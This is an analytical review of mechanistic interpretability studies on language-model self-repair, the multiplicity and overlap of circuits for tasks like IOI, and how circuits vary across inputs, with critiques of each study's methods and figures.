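Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation. They think the compensating parts respond to the primary part's signal the same way before and after the ablation, and that only the signal changes.

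Researchers asked four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the model's answer. They then changed the core's activation and observed how later parts of the model responded.

They describe every change to the core by a number λ, which they call the dose. It is 1 at the core's normal activation, −1 at its activation on the paired statement with the opposite answer, and 0 halfway between. For a replacement value v,

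λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the average of the two activations, and Δ is the paired statement's activation minus the normal one. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 10 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and its average over the whole dataset is 7. Different replacements then give:

| Replacement | λ on the true statement | λ on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Value on the true statement (10) | 1 | −1 |
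| Dataset average (7) | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Value on the false statement (2) | −1 | 1 |
| Zero | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Zero ablation, which is meant to delete the neuron's signal, here more than reverses it on the true statement and strengthens it on the false one. The same ablation can therefore have very different effects on different prompts, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

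To measure how much a later part contributes to the right verdict, Ahmad and colleagues replace its activation with the one it has on the paired statement, with the core shifted by the same dose there, and see how far the verdict's lead falls. According to their law, this contribution is

own + γλ,

where "own" and γ are constants for each part. (They allow "own" to differ between true and false statements.) If γ is positive, the part passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay. If γ is negative, it works against the signal, and they call it a counterweight.

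For example, take a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −2. In the intact model, where λ = 1, it contributes 1 − 2 = −1, so it opposes the right verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes 1, and at λ = −1 it contributes 3. Someone who compared only λ = 1 with λ = 0 would see the part switch from opposing the right verdict to supporting it, and might call it a backup, even though it follows the same rule at all three values of λ.

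Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later neurons and directions, and 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at λ = ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the part's range of responses. They also applied the method to the IOI circuit, where seven of the ten heads it could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

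They conclude that these parts already oppose the core's signal in the intact model, and that ablation reduces this opposition without recruiting anything new. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the parts they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The gap may arise because replacing one natural value with another doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm as much as deleting an output does.

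The evidence for this law is still narrow. Apart from the IOI test, it comes from one task, where the verdict was measured at a single token. The researchers also chose the 81 neurons and directions because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so we can't infer that most compensating parts are counterweights. The straight line held only between λ = −1 and λ = 1, and the response levelled off with larger reversals. The law may therefore fail for some of the ordinary ablations it is meant to explain. These can fall outside that range, especially when the core's activation barely differs between the two statements, which makes Δ small and λ large.

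### Backups or counterweights

Conditional co-ablation and the dose law seem to describe self-repair in opposite ways. Under conditional co-ablation, the network has spare heads that become active when others fail, whereas under the dose law, ablation only weakens the opposition to a signal.

The gradual response in the IOI circuit fits the dose law well. If s is the share of the Name Movers' output that remains, the further loss from ablating a backup is almost exactly

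0.104 − 0.057s.

This has the same form as the law with a negative γ, although the two papers measure the dose and the contribution differently. A head that stayed inactive until the Name Movers failed would give a flat line followed by a jump. However, these figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts, so they could still rise in a nearly straight line if each head switched on at a different point. The dose law also relies on averages, over several hundred pairs of statements in each model.

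Removing the Name Movers and the backups together reduced the lead by 1.30, while the separate effects of the eleven heads add up to only 0.67. Suppression can also produce this pattern, even though joint ablations look like better evidence for spare copies. In the earlier example, one part adds 10 to a logit and another responds by subtracting 7. Removing the first part, or both, lowers the logit by 3, while removing only the second raises it by 7. The joint loss of 3 is larger than the sum of the separate losses, 3 − 7 = −4, even though neither part can replace the other.

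Removing the suspected backup is more informative after the primary part is gone. A part that only suppresses the primary signal would then have nothing to suppress, so removing it should not lower performance. In the IOI circuit, removing the eight backups lowers performance by 0.30 when the Name Movers are intact and by 1.02 when they are gone. The backups must therefore help to produce the right name themselves, unlike the copy-suppression head.

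The dose law allows for this, because a part with a negative γ can still support the right answer overall. A part with own = 1 and γ = −0.6 contributes 0.4 in the intact model and 1 at λ = 0, so it helps in both cases, but more when the core's signal is missing. At λ = 0 the core has the same activation on both statements, so anything the part still contributes to the verdict must depend on information that reached it some other way. A positive "own" is therefore a sign of redundancy, even when γ is negative.

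I think Ahmad and colleagues are probably right that many compensating parts don't need a special mode for responding to damage, but this doesn't show that networks lack substitutes. The iterative inference hypothesis predicts substitutes that need no such mode. If a later head corrects whatever error remains, it will do less when earlier heads have already corrected the error and more when they haven't. The IOI backups behave roughly like this, so they are part of a second route to the answer that already carries a little of the signal in the undamaged model.

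## Whether a task has one circuit or many

Chen and colleagues claim that a language model has many circuits for the same task, that each can do the task alone, and that any two share few edges. They reject the assumption that each function has one mechanism, which they call the functional anisotropy hypothesis. If they are right, a researcher who finds a small circuit has found only one of many possible explanations of the behaviour.

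### Searching for a second circuit

The circuits in their experiments are sheaves, which are circuits that still perform the task when every edge outside them carries only zeros. This test is stricter than the one used for the original IOI circuit, which replaced the outputs of the other heads with their averages. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) introduced the term and the search method, and reported circuits with about 3% of the edges and an accuracy of at least 95%.

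The method gives each edge e an on-off switch and an adjustable number l_e. A function σ turns l_e into a value between 0 and 1, and the higher this value, the more likely the switch is to be on. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only these numbers, to minimise

L = L_fidelity + λ_s L_sparsity + λ_c L_complete + λ_o L_overlap.

The fidelity term rewards choosing the right name over the wrong one. The sparsity term is the average of σ(l_e) over all edges, so it penalises large circuits. The completeness term rewards circuits whose removal leaves the network unable to do the task.

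Chen and colleagues added the overlap term. Once they have a circuit, they search again and penalise the edges it used. Keeping a new edge costs λ_s, while keeping a used one costs λ_s + λ_o (both divided by the total number of edges). Two searches on GPT-2 small gave these circuits for the IOI task:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
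| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the network without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges out of the 2,351 that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges in this graph, so two random selections of the same sizes would share about

1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 = 46 edges,

for an overlap of 1.9%. The real circuits therefore share about twice as many edges as chance predicts.

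The overlap is much larger without the penalty. Two searches that differed only in their random starting points found circuits of 897 and 971 edges with 292 in common, about eleven times as many as expected by chance. The search is clearly biased toward some edges, although it can do without most of them when they are penalized.

The two circuits also share many nodes, which in this graph are MLP blocks and the separate inputs and outputs of attention heads. Circuit A includes 68% of the nodes and circuit B 73%, and the overlap between the two sets is 64%. The circuits mostly connect the same components in different ways, so they are small only if we count edges. The original IOI circuit, by contrast, used 26 of the model's 144 heads.

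### Twenty circuits and other tasks

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times with the penalty. The circuits had an average of 929 edges and an accuracy of 99.6%, and only 11 edges appeared in all 20. Together, the circuits used 7,382 edges, or 23% of the graph.

They see this as evidence against a common core, but the circuits overlap more than chance would predict. Twenty random selections of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and together they would cover about 14,300 edges. The actual circuits vary a lot, but they draw on a limited pool of edges and all include a few of the same ones.

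The results on other tasks were similar. The grammar tasks in this table test whether the model prefers "herself" after "Margaret is describing", and "eyes" to "eye" after "This woman sees these". In the last task, the model has to fill in a variable name in the documentation of a Python function:

| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Overlap of edges | Overlap of nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 64% |
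| Gender of pronouns | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 62% |
| Number of nouns | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 55% |
| Python documentation | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 93% |

Chen and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M. Twenty circuits for the IOI task had 39 edges in common, but they were larger and less accurate than those in GPT-2 small. The Pythia circuits had an average of 2,215 edges and an accuracy of 80%.

### Why these are not spare copies

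Without circuit A, the network's accuracy is only 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. This suggests that circuit B is not a spare copy of A. If it were, the network should still work, because removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place and B works without the rest of the network.

One possible reason is that B cannot work without some of the 96 shared edges. Another is that the remaining 30,000 or so edges interfere with B. For example, suppose A and B have no edges in common, each adds 3 to the lead of the right name, and all the other edges together subtract 4:

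| Edges kept | Lead of the right name |
|---|---|
| All | 2 |
| Only A | 3 |
| Only B | 3 |
| All except A | −1 |
| All except B | −1 |

Each circuit is sufficient when everything else is off, but the full network needs both, so they are not independent backups. Testing each circuit only in isolation would make them look like backups. Chen and colleagues could investigate why the full network needs both by removing all of A except the 96 shared edges. If accuracy stayed low, interference from the other edges would be the more likely cause.

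The completeness term also makes the low figure of 46% hard to interpret. Training penalises a circuit if the rest of the network can do the task without it, which steers the search away from true spare copies and towards circuits whose removal breaks the network. The 46% is partly a result of this selection. It shows that A and B are not spares, but it doesn't establish whether the model has spares elsewhere.

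Chen and colleagues say that the circuits are already active during normal operation, unlike backup heads, which respond to damage. Their main test doesn't establish this, because switching off 96% of the edges gives the remaining components very different inputs from usual. A component can therefore play a role in the isolated circuit that it doesn't play in the full model.

### A circuit with three edges

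The smallest circuit they found may be an example of this. They took the edges that several IOI circuits shared and found that 11 of these were enough for over 90% accuracy. They then tried every smaller combination and found three edges that give the right name 86.7% of the time. These edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to an attention head in the eleventh layer, and then to the output.

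This is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives information about what to copy or suppress but not about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every token. If it then lowers a name's score by 1 for each occurrence, "John", which occurs twice, loses 2 and "Mary" loses 1, which leaves "Mary" with the higher score. The circuit probably gets the right answer this way, even though the same head works against the right answer in the intact model.

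Chen and colleagues also tested whether the model needs any one of the three edges. Removing one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The chain alone doesn't easily explain this drop, because removing one edge already breaks the chain. The second removal must also affect other paths through the model.

When they barred the search from using any of the three edges, it found no IOI circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They then split the sentences by the order of the names and found accurate circuits for each half that used none of these edges. They conclude that no edge is essential once we stop treating IOI as a single task.

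I don't think this follows. In half of the IOI prompts, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is the first name, and in the other half it is the second. A circuit for only one half could succeed by always choosing the name in that position, without detecting which name occurs twice. The IOI task mixes the two orders to rule out this shortcut.

### The argument from counting

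Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, which they call the distributive dense circuit hypothesis. They propose that a task has many accurate circuits with little overlap because there are so many possible circuits that some are bound to produce nearly the same output.

Suppose ten edges add 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 1.0 to the score of "Mary", and the model chooses "Mary" if the total is above 1.4. A circuit may keep any three edges. There are 120 ways to choose them, but the total can take only 22 values, from 0.6 to 2.7 in steps of 0.1, so many circuits must have the same total. Three of them are:

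- 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.5
- 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.5
- 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.5

These circuits have no edges in common, but they give the same output and the same correct answer.

The general argument has four steps:

1. Treat each edge as adding a fixed vector to the model's output, so that a circuit's output depends on the sum of its edges' vectors. For several prompts, join the vectors into one long list of D numbers.
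2. Divide the possible outputs into cells of width δ. If no edge contributes more than B to any number, circuits with s edges can fall into at most about (2sB/δ + 1)^D cells. If there are more circuits than cells, at least two must share a cell, and their outputs differ by at most δ.
3. Count how many circuits overlap heavily with any given circuit. If some cell contains more circuits than this, two of them must have little overlap.
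4. Use the model's margin, which is how far its top answer leads the next one. If the margin is 2 and no logit changes by 1 or more, the top answer stays the same.

The number of circuits grows extremely fast with the size of the network. GPT-2 small has about 10^2,169 possible selections of 1,158 edges.

### What the theorem leaves open

Two circuits that share a cell agree, but both could be wrong. In the example, 0.1 + 0.2 + 1.0 and 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6 both give 1.3, which is too low. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each circuit's output stays close to the full model's. Their main theorem also assumes that two sets of edges with little overlap and matching contributions exist. The counting steps are meant to show when such sets exist.

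The conditions are very hard to meet because each additional prompt multiplies the number of cells. Suppose we want two circuits of 1,158 edges in GPT-2 small with an overlap of at most 4.1%. By my calculation, the third step guarantees such a pair only if there are fewer than about 1.5 trillion cells. Even with ten cells per prompt, 13 prompts would exceed this limit. Such circuits can exist without the guarantee, but then the theorem doesn't explain why the search found them.

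The first step is also doubtful here, because it treats the edges' effects as fixed vectors. That is reasonable for small changes to the full model, but these circuits leave out over 96% of its edges. The remaining components therefore receive different inputs, which changes their contributions.

Chen and colleagues' proof that many circuits exist uses superposition only in the sense that contributions add up, although they describe the result as a direct consequence of superposition. Superposition usually means that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The proof doesn't require the model to do this, or even to have features. A network with a separate neuron for every feature could satisfy the same assumptions. The theorem is therefore not evidence for superposition in the usual sense, and that kind of superposition doesn't by itself imply that a task has many circuits.

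The theorem also does not establish which circuit the intact model uses. The intact model adds up the contributions of all the edges at once. In the example with ten edges, the three circuits are different parts of the same sum, so there is no clear answer to which one the model uses.

### Finding circuits or building them

A search that trains a mask (a set of switches) might build a circuit that the model doesn't normally use. Choosing 1,158 edges out of 32,500 is equivalent to making about 7,200 yes-or-no decisions, while each IOI prompt requires only a choice between two names. With this much freedom, the search could combine unrelated parts of the model into a circuit that solves the task.

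We could test this by running the same search on a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights. If the search still found accurate circuits, the ability would have come from the search itself. If it failed, the circuits would depend on something the model learned, but this wouldn't show that the model normally uses them this way.

Chen and colleagues report another comparison with Edge Pruning, a method that also trains a mask. When the circuits only had to score the right name above the wrong one, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap was 34%. These latter circuits had 499 edges on average, and 226 edges appeared in all of them.

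They suggest that the stricter objective makes the circuits look more stable because it keeps edges that the task doesn't need. That may be part of the reason, but a circuit that reproduces all of the model's predictions is also more likely to work the way the model does, since there are fewer ways to match them all by accident. The number of circuits we find therefore depends on how much of the model's behaviour we require them to reproduce.

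### How the ablation changes the circuit

The choice of ablation also affects how faithful a circuit appears. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* tested the original IOI circuit with several ablation methods. Wang and colleagues' score of 87% came from ablating whole heads, although they described the circuit in terms of the connections between heads. Ablating individual edges outside the circuit instead gave a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. Ablating heads at every token position also gave lower scores than leaving them intact at the positions where the circuit uses them.

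The score also depends on how we average it. Suppose the right name leads by 4 on one prompt and by 0.1 on another in the full model, and by 3 and 1 in the circuit. If we average the leads first, the circuit keeps 2/2.05, or 98%, of the full model's lead. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. The IOI circuit has this problem, with scores of tens of thousands of per cent on a few prompts.

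Which circuit is correct can also depend on the type of ablation, because different types test different things. The same paper describes a tiny transformer, built by hand so that its workings are known, that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each token. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge. Resample ablation replaces it with the same positions from another input, so the circuit doesn't need the edge.

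Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with ACDC, a method that tests edges one at a time instead of training a mask. They ran it several times on the IOI task, changing only the order in which it examined the heads in each layer. With resample ablation, the circuits had an average of 353 edges, and 174 edges, about half the average, appeared in every run. With zero ablation, the average rose to 2,195 edges, but only 302, about 14% of the average, appeared in every run.

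Zero ablation makes the task harder because a circuit must also supply everything the rest of the model normally provides, such as typical activation levels. There may be many ways to do this that are unrelated to choosing between two names, and I suspect this explains some of the variety among the circuits.

### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

We can avoid the uncertainty of a search by checking every possible circuit, but only in very small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connections. They ran each possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

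They then tried to explain what each neuron in these circuits does in terms of logic gates. XOR has several equivalent descriptions, including:

- "a or b, but not both a and b"
- "a and not b, or b and not a"

An explanation counted as valid if each neuron's activations could be split into zeros and ones that matched its gate's output. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid explanations, so this tiny network had over 45,000 in total.

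Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps. A group matched a step if changing either one had the same effect on the output. Both algorithms passed this test, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network. A proposed mechanism may therefore pass a causal test perfectly and still not be the only one that does.

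As the network's hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations grew from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. This suggests that a network trained on more tasks has fewer alternative circuit explanations, which could matter for language models.

Méloux and colleagues checked the circuits exhaustively, so these results can't be a side effect of training a mask. But many of the 85 circuits must overlap, because there are only 18 connections and two circuits count as different even if one is just the other plus a harmless connection. The study therefore shows that the usual tests don't single out one explanation, which is a weaker claim than that a network has many circuits with almost nothing in common.

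### When no second circuit appears

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked directly for a second circuit and didn't find one. Their paper, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied how models distinguish people from inanimate things. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should predict a word like "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", a word like "storm". They compared the average logits of several hundred nouns of each kind in GPT-2 small and three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

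They ranked edges by their estimated effect on this difference. To test a circuit, they patched its edges from the "inspected" sentence into a run on the "flooded" one and measured how much of the difference between the two sentences this restored. Restoring at least 85% of it took 1.7% of the edges in one model and between 7% and 13% in the others. Searches on different samples of sentences found circuits that overlapped by 80% to 100%.

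Punzo and colleagues then removed each model's circuit and searched again among the remaining edges. The best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the difference in every model. When they removed only the 20 highest-ranked edges, the best circuit restored less than 6%. Removing other groups of 20 edges did much less damage, and the model kept at least 58% of the difference even without the most damaging group.

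This result seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' finding, but the two searches could easily miss different things. Punzo and colleagues scored each edge separately, which is a poor way to find redundant parts, instead of training a mask to find combinations that work together. They acknowledge that a different objective, or a much larger set of edges, might reveal a backup. They also replaced activations with those from a similar sentence instead of with zeros, which may leave fewer ways to do the task.

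The results also agree that several routes may begin with the same few edges, so removing those edges would disable all of the routes. In the animacy study, the edge from the input to the first MLP block was among the most important. The same edge begins the three-edge IOI circuit, and Chen and colleagues found no good circuit for the full IOI task without those three edges. Two circuits can therefore overlap very little and still depend on the same early step.

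## Whether different inputs to the same task use different components

A task may lack a single small circuit because the network handles different inputs with different parts. Arithmetic is a plausible example. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Nikankin and colleagues argued that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general procedure. Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a simple numerical pattern, such as a number in a certain range, and raises the scores of the answers that fit. A neuron that favours answers between 90 and 100 could help with 36 + 59 but not with 12 + 31. Two sums could therefore use almost entirely different neurons, even though the model solves both in the same general way.

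The IOI circuit fails systematically on certain types of input, including harmless ones, according to a 2024 study by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso cited in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). These failures could mean that the circuit lacks parts that only some sentences need.

### A circuit that fits none of its inputs

Suppose a task has three prompts, and each relies on three parts of the network:

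| Prompt | Parts it relies on | Of these, parts in the task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D | A, B |
| 2 | A, C, E | A, C |
| 3 | B, C, F | B, C |

If the task's circuit consists of every part that at least half the prompts rely on, it contains A, B and C. This circuit matches none of the prompts, because each prompt uses only two of these parts and also relies on one part outside the circuit.

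The usual tests could easily miss this. If each part adds 1 to the right answer's lead on the prompts that rely on it, the lead in the full model is 3 on every prompt. Keeping only A, B and C leaves a lead of 2, so the model still answers every prompt correctly. Removing A, B and C reduces the lead to 1, so the circuit also looks important.

Li and Subramani measure how well a task's circuit matches its individual inputs with a score they call reuse. For each input, they calculate

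(parts of the input's circuit that are also in the task's circuit) / (all parts of the input's circuit)

and average the results. In the example, reuse is 2/3, or 67%. If a part had to appear on at least 75% of prompts instead of 50%, no part would qualify, and reuse would be zero. We therefore can't interpret a reuse score without knowing the threshold.

### Components recur, but neurons mostly don't

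Li and Subramani tested five open models with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, logical expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. They used 1,000 examples per task and kept the top-scoring 10% of parts on each example. A part had to be kept on half the examples to count as part of the task's circuit.

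High reuse could mean that the model needs the same parts for every task. To check this, they also measured specificity by ablating a task's own circuit, then the circuits of the other five tasks, and comparing the effects on the original task. Suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by an average of 40. The specificity gap is then 20 points. A gap near zero means that a task depends on its own circuit no more than on the other tasks' circuits.

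They did this with integrated gradients and again with RelP:

| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap | Integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are therefore consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. These tests used zero ablation, but mean ablation gave the same pattern.

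Gemma 2 2B, one of the models, shows why the components recur so often. It has only 234 components, and 26 of them are MLP blocks. A task's circuit is the top 10%, or about 23 components, and on average over 93% of these were MLP blocks. The circuit for almost any task therefore includes most of the model's MLP blocks and little else. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block without sharing any of the neurons that matter. I don't think the 88.6% figure is good evidence that each task has a stable circuit of its own.

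The circuits overlapped in Llama 3.2 3B as well as in the Gemma models. All six shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads put 76% of its attention on the marker at the start of the text. The addition circuit was more specific to its task than the others were. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that it did not share with another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

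Although neuron reuse is low, a task's examples do share some important neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, each example's list had about 24,000 neurons, and on average about 2,200 neurons appeared in the lists for at least half of a task's examples. Across the five models, ablating the recurring neurons lowered accuracy more than ablating the same number of random ones, and the difference was about half of the original accuracy. For each task, the models seem to use a limited group of neurons often, along with a much larger group that changes from one example to the next.

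### What changes between IOI sentences

IOI didn't fit this pattern. Ablating the neurons that recurred across IOI sentences left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani followed this up by removing sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the 256 features that recurred on at least half the sentences, the model still got every answer right. But removing the top 10% of features for each sentence cut the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

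This is the study's clearest evidence that different inputs rely on different parts, but it doesn't show that the model has several ways of finding the name. Even a model that always followed the same steps would need different features for different names, because a feature for "Mary" is no use in a sentence about Jack and Kelly. The comparison is also uneven, because a sentence's own list contained roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features.

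On all six tasks, feature circuits in this model behaved much like neuron circuits. Reuse averaged 17% for features and 9% for neurons, but was at least 91% for components on every task. The specificity gap was nearly the same for features and neurons, but feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits.

Most of the difference in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features but only 4% for neurons. This could be because different neurons carry out different arithmetic heuristics but contribute to the same features, though Li and Subramani did not test this. Feature splitting doesn't seem to be the main cause of the low reuse on other tasks. With a dictionary four times as large, reuse stayed about the same on two of the three tasks they checked and fell slightly on addition. These results are preliminary because they come from a single model.

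Some of the apparent variation between inputs may come from errors in the scores, which can make two inputs appear to use different neurons when they use the same ones. When integrated gradients and RelP scored components on the same example, their scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The component circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 23%, while those that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. The choice of scoring method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

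### Why small groups of neurons can still recur

A reuse score of 3.9% seems hard to reconcile with the neuron communities that Shilov and colleagues found, such as the six neurons that make a model choose a suitable word after "an". But the two studies defined circuits very differently:

| | Li and Subramani | Shilov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons kept for each input | About 23,000 to 35,000 (10%) | 150 (0.03%) |
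| Requirement for recurring | A neuron appears on at least half of a task's examples | Two neurons appear together at least five times and far more often than chance predicts |
| Choice of inputs | Six tasks chosen in advance | Mostly ordinary text |

The size of the lists makes a big difference to reuse. If the same six neurons appeared on every example of a task, they would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the reuse of a circuit with 23,000 neurons. Many of the other neurons probably have small effects, so minor errors in the scores could change which ones are included. But size can't be the whole explanation, because reuse was still much lower than for components when Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of neurons. Even these lists, though, were more than 15 times as long as those of Shilov and colleagues.

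The threshold matters because a small group of neurons can be essential for some of a task's inputs but not others. Suppose ten groups of neurons each handle a tenth of all addition problems. Each group would appear reliably on its own problems, but none would appear on half of all problems, so the task's circuit would leave out all ten. Community discovery could find these groups, since it only requires their neurons to appear together unusually often.

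How often components are reused also depends on how broadly a task is defined. Nearly all the prompts on which the "an" community passed its tests have the same last word and require the same kind of choice. A science exam covers many subjects, so we should expect few neurons to recur across its questions. In Gemma 2 2B, feature reuse was 29% for the colour questions, which follow a fixed format, but between 2% and 5% for the science questions. A task with one name may consist of many smaller behaviours, each with its own small circuit. However, Shilov and colleagues' communities covered only about a tenth of their prompts, so we don't know whether this is true of most behaviours.

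### The same head with different signals

Even if two inputs use the same attention head, different things may cause the head to attend to a word. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) studied these causes by tracing a separate circuit for each IOI sentence. Its method, ACC++, traces what caused the attention, whereas attribution graphs, which also describe single prompts, take the attention patterns as given.

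A head's attention score from position d to position s, before the softmax, is

x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σ_k σ_k (x_d · u_k)(v_k · x_s).

Here x_d and x_s are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and the matrix Ω combines the head's query and key weights. The right-hand side splits the score into terms, one for each pair of directions u_k and v_k, weighted by σ_k. For example, u_k might represent "looking for a name" and v_k might represent "is a name". The head would then attend from a position whose vector has a large component along u_k to one whose vector has a large component along v_k.

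Franco and colleagues define a signal as the amount that one earlier component writes along one of these directions. They estimate how much each signal contributes to the attention, then remove the most important ones until the attention falls below a threshold. They add the removed signals to the circuit as edges and repeat the process for the heads that wrote those signals. On IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges.

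The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups, according to whether the right answer was the first or the second name in the sentence, and the wording made little difference. The circuits in Pythia-160M fell into many smaller groups, mostly according to the wording. A circuit averaged over all IOI sentences would hide these differences in both models.

The two groups in GPT-2 small share many signals, but one of the Name Mover Heads receives very different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". This signal leads the Name Mover to attend to "Kelly". In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, which the same signal can't identify, so the Name Mover relies on more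 general signals about repetition and parallel structure.

The two groups could be branches of one larger circuit rather than two separate circuits. With either order, the model has to detect which name occurs twice. If it does this in the same way for both orders, the result could determine which signals reach the Name Mover.

Franco and colleagues found a similar mixture of shared and separate parts when they translated the sentences into Spanish, French and Portuguese. In the multilingual model mGPT, the circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Circuits for different languages shared many components, but the signals between those components often differed.

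The meanings of the signals are less certain than the groups themselves. A language model wrote the descriptions, and only 63% of those for GPT-2 small passed a test of whether they fit the signal's strongest examples better than they fit random text. ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal. Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one group would work on sentences from the other.

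### Different circuits that do the same thing

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran this kind of test on a simpler task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again, and has to continue with the target word. The rule is the same regardless of the words, so the researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They used five conditions: four frequency bands and a control that sampled words according to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three samples per condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

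In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands overlapped by an average of only 37%. Circuits from separate samples of the same band overlapped by 39%, barely more, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency.

To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that all five conditions shared, then added the edges that appeared in only one condition. Specialised edges would help mainly in the condition they came from. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by an average of 75.6 percentage points in their own condition and 73.3 points in the others, so 97% of the benefit transferred. In the smallest model, 81% transferred.

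In the largest model, the edges that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. But in every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% of the performance. A search can drop a different useful edge each time, so requiring an edge to appear in every circuit can hide a mechanism that all the inputs use.

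The internal representations were also interchangeable across bands. The researchers inserted the last-position residual stream from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time.

Word frequency still had some effect. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits for the common bands reached only 72% on the rare ones. The circuits for rare words were also slightly larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues think these circuits transfer better because they contain most of the edges that the circuits for common words need.

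### Keeping an edge or everything a part sends

The accuracy of these circuits depends on which connections the experimenters leave intact. Suppose a head has edges to ten later parts of the network, and the circuit includes only one of them. An edge-level test ablates the other nine. A source-level test leaves all ten intact because the head belongs to the circuit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use something like the source-level test.

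In the largest model, the circuit made of edges shared by all five conditions had an accuracy of about 12% in the edge-level test and 97% in the source-level test. Most of the accuracy in the source-level test came from edges outside the circuit, so using only that test would make the shared edges wrongly appear to be enough to do the task.

### Could the tests detect a real difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues' failure to find specialised circuits would mean little if their tests couldn't detect them. To check the tests, they trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or give an answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recalling answers from the table depended on MLP blocks.

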